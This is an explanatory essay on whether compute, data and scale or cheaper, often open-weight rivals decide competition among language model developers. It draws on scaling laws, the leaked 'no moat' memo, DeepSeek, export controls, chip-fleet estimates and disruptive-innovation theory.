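# Compute and scale or cheaper rivals: what decides competition between language model developers

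## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and plans by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Dozens of companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build good ones, and observers disagree about what decides the competition. Some think that all developers use much the same methods, so the one with the most computing power and data will lead. They rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. Others think that rivals with far less money can copy the leaders, undercut them or find better methods, so the leaders' spending gives them little lasting advantage. The best-known text on this side is a memo leaked from Google in 2023, whose writer thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides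 mean different things by losing.

### How a language model is made

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it predicts the next one, and it repeats this step to produce an answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model computes its predictions using its parameters, which are billions to trillions of numbers adjusted during training.

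The developer first pretrains the model by running a very large body of text through it and repeatedly making slight adjustments to its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says he thinks that most of the intelligence comes from pretraining, and that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness what this one simple process produces.

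Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not measure any of this. Models with similar loss can therefore differ widely in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss (about 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored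 137, below o3.

Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes and, by extension, the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. RL needs more, since the model has to generate enormous numbers of attempts. Inference, the everyday running of the finished model, also takes compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that many developers now use extra compute during inference to get better answers from the same parameters.

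Data means the text for pretraining and the tasks and graders for RL, and it can also include another model's answers. Training on those answers is called distillation, and it lets a developer acquire some of a rival's capability without repeating the rival's work. Method means the design of the network, the filtering and mixing of the data, and the training algorithms. Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute multiplier. If an old method needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a result that a new one reaches with 10^25, the multiplier is three.

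In practice these contributions are hard to separate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's published loss figures that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, and that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found something similar in models whose parameters are public. With perplexity held fixed, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best of those models. These findings don't establish that method mattered more than compute, because RL and inference also use chips, and loss figures don't show how much of the later gain came from better ideas rather than more hardware.

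Developers also differ in how they release their models. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed partners. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and code, so that others could rebuild it. There are gradations, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that openness in AI can mean many different things. Releasing weights affects competition because the developer cannot take them back, and any company with suitable chips can then sell access to the model if the licence allows it. Competition among those hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

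### Symmetric and asymmetric contests

In a symmetric contest, rivals use the same methods, so the quantity of their inputs determines their ranking. For example, two labs might pretrain on similar text and run similar RL, but one has five times as many chips. In an asymmetric contest, a weaker rival uses different or cheaper methods that cancel out the stronger rival's investment.

The second term is military. According to Metz and Johnson (2001), in *Asymmetry and U.S. Military Strategy*, it first appeared explicitly in American joint doctrine in 1995, where it meant only a fight between unlike forces, such as aircraft against ground troops. They widened it to "acting, organizing, and thinking differently than opponents" to gain an advantage. Adversaries choose asymmetric means partly because they cannot afford forces comparable to those of the United States, according to a briefing from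 RAND, an American research organisation, on the asymmetric threats that a 1997 Pentagon review had stressed. That motive carries over easily to AI.

Metz and Johnson thought that most asymmetric advantages were short-lived because the enemy eventually adjusts. Blitzkrieg worked for a year or two, until the Soviets found ways to counter it. The exceptions they had in mind belonged to the side that could keep outspending everyone else. A published training method looks similar to blitzkrieg. The USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits Chinese labs in *Two Loops* (2026) with architectural and training advances that are now industry standards. But the leaders can use a standard method too, and once they do, the lab with the most chips is probably ahead again. Giving the model away is harder to counter, because a lab that depends on fees cannot match a price of zero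 without losing them.

Commentators disagree on whether China's free models are part of a plan. Peter Burns, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, treats them as a deliberate economic weapon. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, see no grand strategy, only private firms adapting to a shortage of chips. In their account, open release brought these firms help from outside researchers and let foreign cloud companies carry much of the cost of inference. Metz and Johnson would have called this asymmetry "by default". A price cut hurts the leading developers equally whether or not it was planned, but Metz and Johnson expected a deliberate opponent to change tactics more readily once someone had countered its first ones.

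Most rivals combine the two kinds of competition. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers, pretrain large models and then train them with reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI does. They differ from OpenAI in price and in how they release their models.

### What "overturning the leaders" can mean

A claim that cheap rivals will overturn the leaders may mean that one of them will build the most capable model, that they will match the leaders some months later at a fraction of the cost, or that they will destroy the profits that pay for the lead. An invented example shows how one of these can happen without the others.

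Suppose a lab called Alpha spends $6 billion a year on training. It sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million and pays $2 per million to run the chips, which leaves $8 billion before training and $2 billion after. In January it releases a new model. A follower called Beta spends $200 million and in July releases an open-weight model as good as Alpha's January model. Hosting companies sell access to Beta's model at $2 per million tokens. Alpha releases a better model the same week, so Beta never has the best model that year.

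Beta has nonetheless matched Alpha cheaply, six months later. Alpha's profits now depend on how much of its business can make do with January's quality. If a fifth can, and leaves, Alpha keeps $6.4 billion and can still pay for the next model. If four-fifths leaves, Alpha keeps $1.6 billion and, despite having the best model in the world, cannot pay for a better one unless investors make up the difference. Alpha might then lose its lead too, since it would train less while Beta catches up. Burns thinks China hopes to slow the American labs in this way, by taking away their returns, and leapfrog them later.

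People mix these meanings when they argue. Burns writes that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 rivals Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and also that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about six months. Both can be true because Anthropic was already selling a stronger and more expensive model, Fable 5, so matching Opus 4.8 did not mean matching the frontier.

Very few writers on cheaper rivals predict that one will take the outright lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, concedes that no single Chinese company may ever beat the top American labs on every measure, and expects different firms to lead in different areas, as ByteDance does in video. Claims that rivals can match the leaders at lower cost are far more common. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts Chinese models at about 90% of American capability for a fraction of the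 cost, though this is more a figure of speech than a measurement. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry about profits as a fear that models will become a commodity if open ones stay capable enough at a much lower cost, which it says would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investor has money at stake, and the hardest 5% of queries could easily bring in much more than 5% of the revenue.

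### Who competes in December 2026

Gul describes the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep their best models closed.

Many other developers, most of them Chinese, are some months behind them, and most of those publish their weights. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and MiniMax all maintain model families. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. Estimates of how far behind these firms are vary with who is measuring and what they measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber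 capabilities, Axios reports, while Shao and Graylin say that open models may be no more than a few months behind in general.

Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, have very large numbers of chips and are still not among the three, which counts against the view that hardware alone decides the competition. Nvidia has a different interest because it sells the chips. It gives away its Nemotron models in the hope, according to Axios, that customisable AI will increase demand for chips.

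Finally, if a better idea can beat a bigger budget, small new labs are the most likely to show it. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model in July 2026 but has not reached the frontier. The model is open-weight and meant for customers to adapt.

### What turns on the answer

Some government policies already assume that compute matters. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI, which works only if fewer chips mean weaker models. Shao and Graylin say that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become more efficient, and USCC agrees that those labs innovate close to the frontier despite tight limits on compute. Neither observation shows how well the same labs would do with all the chips they wanted. Other rules apply above a threshold of training compute. The European Union's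 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. With a compute multiplier of ten, a developer could get the capability of a 10^26 FLOP model from 10^25 FLOP, and distillation might reduce the compute needed further. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who would rather base limits on perplexity than on compute, largely because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. How long the leading labs could pause depends on how close behind the others are.

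The two sides part on these questions of fact:

- How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?
- Can better methods stand in for compute, and do they help a poor lab more than a rich one that copies them?
- How many months behind are the cheaper models, and does the lag grow on harder or less familiar tests?
- How do Chinese labs keep up with fewer chips, and how much do they depend on distilling the models they are chasing?
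- Do buyers move to cheaper models once those are good enough, and for which kinds of work?
- The leading labs now use their own models to speed up research. Will that widen their lead, or will the gains reach followers just as quickly?

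## The case that compute, data and scale decide the contest

Proponents of scale argue that a language model improves by a predictable amount when its developer uses more compute and data. In their view, the main methods are common knowledge, so rivals with similar inputs end up with similar models, and a developer who wants to be ahead has to buy more inputs. A developer with a small budget may well think of a better method, but the leaders can adopt it within months and run it on far more chips. This argument is about who has the most capable model. Its proponents can accept that followers will match last year's models cheaply and that the leader may not make a profit.

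### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this idea is older than the market for language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if their compute will never grow, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But not long after the project ends, much more compute becomes available, and a simple method that can use it overtakes the hand-crafted one.

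The policy paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Sutton's essay to help explain why leading developers spend so much on chips. But Sutton was comparing methods rather than companies. Computation gets cheaper for everybody, so a lab with few chips can follow his advice as readily as a lab with many. Drawing a conclusion about competition from his lesson requires knowing how much each extra unit of compute improves a model.

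### Scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell along smooth power laws as they added parameters, data or compute. With enough data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. That fits the view that size matters more than clever design, although width and depth are fairly routine design choices, and the result doesn't rule out gains from more radical changes.

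Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on nearly every test. This slightly weakens the simplest version of the scale view, because two models with equal compute performed quite differently depending on how that compute was divided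 between parameters and text. However, DeepMind published its method, so other developers could use it too.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. These two penalties make up the reducible loss. Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP, so for a fixed C, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

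The best split is the one at which moving a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Solving for it makes both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, and 10^−0.154 is 0.70. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
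| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 0.109 | 1.799 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but steadily, so a developer can estimate how much the next model will improve before paying to train it.

The exact values need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and could not reproduce the fit. Hoffmann's group had rounded its values too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The refitted exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, which raise the gain from ten times the compute only slightly, to about 34%. The refit changes the best ratio much more, from the 100 or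 more tokens per parameter in the table above to about 20, as in Chinchilla itself.

The regularity still holds at the size of today's models. Microsoft fitted a law of the same kind to MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The law's exponent of 0.177 means that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) tested the regularity more strictly by fitting a curve to much smaller models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints. When extrapolated about 130-fold in compute, the curve predicted the final loss to within 0.3%.

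Scaling laws predict loss, which is only part of what makes a model capable or worth selling. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this case as a warning that more scale may not bring proportionate economic value. It also describes the laws as observed regularities that could break down beyond the tested range.

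### The limit on data

The formula also shows a possible weakness in the argument, because better models need much more text as well as more chips. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens of training data, and one ten times larger needs 292 trillion. Lohn (2023) warned in *Scaling AI* that demand for good text might exceed the internet's supply.

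Suppose developers could find no more than 14 trillion tokens, the amount in the middle row of the table, and put all further compute into larger models. The next tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 25% instead of 30%, the second by 15% and the third by 8%. The penalty for finite data would stay at 0.085 however large the models became. A data limit would therefore slow progress gradually over several generations of models.

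Developers can work around a shortage of training data. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on repeated text, and the loss still followed a power law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. Developers can also have models write new training text, or move effort into RL, which depends more on tasks and graders than on documents. Both use a lot of compute, so developers who use them to make up for a lack of data need more chips.

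If these remedies failed, the leading developers would probably suffer most. All developers draw on much the same public text, and once it ran out, a bigger budget would buy less and less improvement over a follower. Private data, such as records of how customers use a product, might then decide which developers lead, and those with the most customers have the most of these records.

### How far the methods are shared

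The second premise, that rivals use the same methods, has decent support for pretraining. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 17 he traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and the rest came from other people's published research. He thinks even this overstates the company's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

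Reasoning models are another example. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with RL to work through problems in steps. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Amodei judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 essentially replicated o1, at similar scale and with similar results.

Amodei expected this quick catching up to be temporary. Developers were then spending so little on RL that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He called this stage a "crossover point" that would pass as spending on RL rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. Nearly two years later, several Chinese developers are still only months behind the frontier, so either this stage lasted longer than he expected or something besides cheap RL was keeping them close.

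Nobody outside the leading labs knows how much of their work remains secret, and Barnett's catalogue covers only published methods. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold important unpublished methods, compute explains less of their lead than the scale view implies. Even so, cheaper rivals would gain little unless they could find the same methods or learn them from the models' outputs.

### Why cheaper methods may not help cheaper rivals

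In his January 2025 essay, Amodei mainly replies to people who took DeepSeek's low training costs as proof that expensive chips no longer mattered. He starts from a simplified curve on which a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A new method with a compute multiplier of 2 cuts each of these costs in half. He writes that leading companies find small multipliers of about 1.2 all the time, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

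Amodei says that a company with such a method will keep spending at least as much and train a smarter model, rather than pocket the savings. On his numbers, $100 million would now buy a model that solves about 66% of the tasks. A rival that invents the method gets the same improvement, but at its own, lower level of spending.

Amodei also thought DeepSeek-V3's cost was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three to four times less to train. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which might account for another factor of two. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal, and he doubted that DeepSeek had managed even that. He did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings. Amodei runs a competitor of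 DeepSeek and wrote the essay to argue for tighter export controls, so he was not a neutral judge. He also gave the cost of his own company's model only as "a few $10M's".

Amodei's argument that efficiency makes compute more valuable does not follow from the scaling laws alone. On Hoffmann's curve, a lab with a better method starts from a lower loss, so its next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than it would have with the old method. On Amodei's curve, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points whatever the method. His argument therefore holds only if later gains are worth more than earlier ones. He believes they are, and says a factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a doctorate. Whether he is right depends on what customers and researchers will pay for. He could be right about hard research but wrong about ordinary work, where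 cheaper models may be good enough.

The leading labs have behaved as he predicted. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Part of this spending pays for serving customers, so the figures don't show that all the savings went into smarter models. There has also been at least one exception, since OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT but, as Epoch AI notes, didn't do so with GPT-5.

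### Finding new methods also takes compute

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a poor lab can't hope to out-think a rich one with good researchers alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data.

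The estimate supports both sides. A lab with more chips can try more ideas and test them at larger sizes, so it should find more multipliers and be the first to find them. But as Epoch AI points out, a competitor who learns what worked can skip the failures and get the same result for a fraction of the cost. Research compute may therefore do little to stop rivals from catching up.

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations by adding up the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Many needed little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses 250,000 times as much. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they only made the same calculation run faster, although some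 of these still required many chips to test. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and the compute used to train GPT-2 could still have developed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that limits on compute, including export controls, were unlikely to slow the search for better algorithms dramatically.

But his data also show that, among innovations that did need training runs, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices explain only part of the increase. If the trend continued, a typical innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the typical hardware would be about 1,000 H100s, which many firms but few university groups could afford.

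The study leaves out most of what a rich lab uses its research compute for. It excludes failed experiments, follow-up work showing that a method still helped in large models, everything inside closed labs, and all of reinforcement learning. Barnett estimated the compute behind an idea now known to be good, and a lab choosing among a hundred untested ideas needs more. He adds that researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and dropped bad ideas sooner, so those in the study used more than they strictly needed.

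The evidence is mixed on how much of that bill a lab can avoid by running small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. In the version of its model that accounts for experiments at frontier scale, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. That result depends heavily on including the scale of experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that researchers always need frontier scale, since carefully tuned models of a few million parameters already follow scaling laws, though it advises caution in extrapolating from them. The forecast of MAI-Base-2's loss in *Universal scaling law* relied mostly on models with an estimated 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters. A mid-sized lab can afford models of that size,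 and chips probably limit how many ideas it can try more than whether it can try any.

### The build-out

The leading developers are investing heavily in scale. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips* indicate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

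Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for individual developers at the end of 2025, with each fleet expressed as a number of H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
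| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The three developers with the most compute are also the three leading labs, as the scale view predicts, but the gaps in compute among the five developers are too small to explain much. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Under Hoffmann's law, that would reduce the reducible loss by only 6%, even if each company had used all its compute for one training run. One of Amodei's medium-sized multipliers would more than cancel that advantage. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was not at the frontier. xAI had the least compute of the five, yet its Grok 4 was the largest training run whose size Epoch AI could estimate, though the leading labs have disclosed little about their recent runs. The scaling laws are therefore a reason to expect a developer with a tenth of the compute to fall behind, but they give almost no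 reason to expect any particular order among developers with similar amounts.

The leaders' compute also cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. This was possible partly because the leading labs were still using a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how quickly that share could rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from a base already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth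 dramatically.

A slowdown in compute growth would not necessarily help the followers. A follower with the same methods as the leader and a tenth of its compute would reach the leader's present level in about 20 months if both developers' compute grew fourfold a year. If both only doubled their compute each year, it would take more than three years.

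## The case that cheaper rivals can overturn the leaders

People who expect cheaper rivals to win make four separate arguments. Copying a model costs less than inventing one. Many buyers need only a model that is good enough. Each further unit of compute yields less improvement. And somebody may find a method that makes today's investments obsolete. Cheap copies and good-enough models would mostly reduce the leaders' profits, while a new method could end their lead.

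### Copying is cheaper than discovering

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated the "no moat" memo inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors. A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

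Sernau was reacting to a leak in early March, when somebody put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online. Within six weeks, hobbyists and university groups had got it running on a MacBook and trained chatbots on top of it. One of these chatbots, Vicuna, cost $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the web. Another, Koala, cost $100, and more than half the time human judges either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau thought outsiders were doing "with $100 and 13B params" what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

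Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adjust a model after pretraining with little compute, made much of this possible. A weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. LoRA leaves them fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, for instance one of 5,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,000, which together hold only 80,000. People could make such an update in an evening and share it, and others could add their own on top. Sernau concluded that many quick improvements to small models would outweigh the initial advantage of a larger model, and that retraining giant models from scratch put Google at a disadvantage. He also thought Google couldn't keep its research secret, since its researchers kept leaving for other companies and took their knowledge with them.

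Sernau's practical predictions have held up well. Cheap fine-tuning is routine, and so is distillation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer, a family of models for laptops. Google has also followed Sernau's advice to publish the weights of small models by releasing its Gemma family.

Sernau's bolder predictions have mostly failed. He expected small models to win, but the strongest open-weight models are now very large. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Vicuna. Stacked updates did not replace pretraining either, and the strongest open-weight models come from companies that pretrain their own, not from volunteers. He also expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI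 changed its stance. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, open-weight models repeatedly caught up with closed ones between 2023 and 2026 but never took a substantial lead, according to Tunguz's *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*.

Sernau's best-known claim was that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable. This claim is harder to judge, because free models have usually been comparable to the closed models of some months earlier. People have kept paying for closed models, and in August 2026 Nolan described the American market as increasingly dominated by companies that sell them.

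In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), a group that included some of Koala's developers explained why the early comparisons had looked so good. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of ChatGPT's output. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, which impressed human judges, but they hardly improved on tasks that the output did not cover. Starting from a better pretrained model helped far more. Vicuna's $300 did not include the cost of pretraining, because Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA.

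The cheaper rival could also be a well-funded company rather than Sernau's hobbyists. Such a company can pretrain its own model, skip the experiments that failed elsewhere and distil what it can from the leader. DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are the examples people now cite. This is a much better case for cheap copying than Vicuna was, but the follower still needs a leader to copy. That explains how a rival could match the frontier cheaply some months late, but gives little reason to expect it to get ahead. Whether a cheaper model that arrives months later is enough to compete depends on the buyers.

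### Good enough and cheap

In the 1990s Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed a theory of why well-run companies lose to makers of worse products. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates it. In many industries products improve faster than customers' needs grow, so established companies end up offering more than buyers at the bottom of the market can use. An entrant sells those buyers a worse but cheaper product. The established companies have little reason to fight for their least profitable customers, and the entrant improves its product and moves upmarket.

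Christensen's favourite example was steel. In econlife's (2012) retelling, mini-mills melted scrap in electric furnaces to make cheap, inferior steel, and the big integrated mills happily left them the low end to concentrate on expensive steel for cars and washing machines. At first, the mini-mills couldn't afford the equipment to make high-quality sheet. Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption* dates the change to 1987, when a new process, continuous thin-slab casting, made sheet steel affordable for them, although it was not initially good enough for the most demanding customers. So even in the standard example, the entrants needed a new technique as well as low prices.

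*Foundations for Growth*, an article for managers on how to use the theory, sets two conditions for this kind of disruption. Some buyers must already have a better product than they need, and the entrant must be able to make good money at a deep discount. The article uses retailing to show why established companies retreat. Department stores had a gross margin of 40% and sold their stock three times a year, which earned them 120% a year on the money tied up in stock. Discount stores earned nearly as much from a margin of 23% by selling their stock more than five times a year. If the department stores had matched those prices, their return would have fallen to about 70%. They could earn 150% by giving the shelf space to cosmetics and fashion instead, so each step of the retreat made sense to their managers.

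Language models only partly meet the condition that buyers already have more than they need. *Foundations for Growth* suggests looking at whether customers will pay more for an improved product, because if they will, the current one doesn't yet exceed their needs. Tunguz, an investor, notes that the prices of frontier models keep rising while firms such as Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, replace some of them with open models. Apparently open models are already good enough for some work, but customers will still pay for better models for other work.

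*Foundations for Growth* warns that an entrant without attractive returns won't get the repeated investment it needs to keep moving upmarket. Developers who publish their weights may struggle to earn those returns. A company that hosts their model can accept a thin margin because it didn't pay for the training. The developer has to recover that cost, may receive nothing from the host, and needs several hundred million dollars or more for its next model.

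The theory has a mixed record. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* put 77 of Christensen's own examples to experts on each industry. The theory has four elements: established companies keep improving their products, give customers more than they need, are able to respond to the entrant, and flounder. The experts found all four in only seven cases. In 78% of cases, they did not think the established companies had exceeded their customers' needs. Data rates in local computer networks rose quickly, for instance, but customers found uses for the extra speed. Something similar may be happening with AI, since Tunguz reports that firms that switch to open models spend the savings on more tokens.

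But this offers the leading labs less comfort than it seems to, because established companies floundered in 62% of the same 77 cases, often for reasons outside the theory. Hand animation, for example, lost to computers because it was too expensive, even though it didn't give customers more than they wanted. Christensen picked the cases as examples of disruption, so the 62% doesn't show how often such threats succeed in general. But the cases do show that a cheap rival can win even when customers would still like something better.

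AI also differs from steel in two ways. First, once the mini-mills could make sheet steel, the big mills had little left above it to retreat to, but the AI market has no known top of this kind. Second, the American developers have not retreated from the bottom of the market. TechCentral.ie reports that cheap open models from China led them to lower prices and build cheaper models of their own. This protects their customer base better than retreating protected the mills', but it costs them some of the profit at stake.

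### Giving models away

A developer can give its models away if it earns its money elsewhere. In an open letter of July 2024 on why Meta published its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving them away didn't reduce its income as it would a closed developer's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules, and he expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run.

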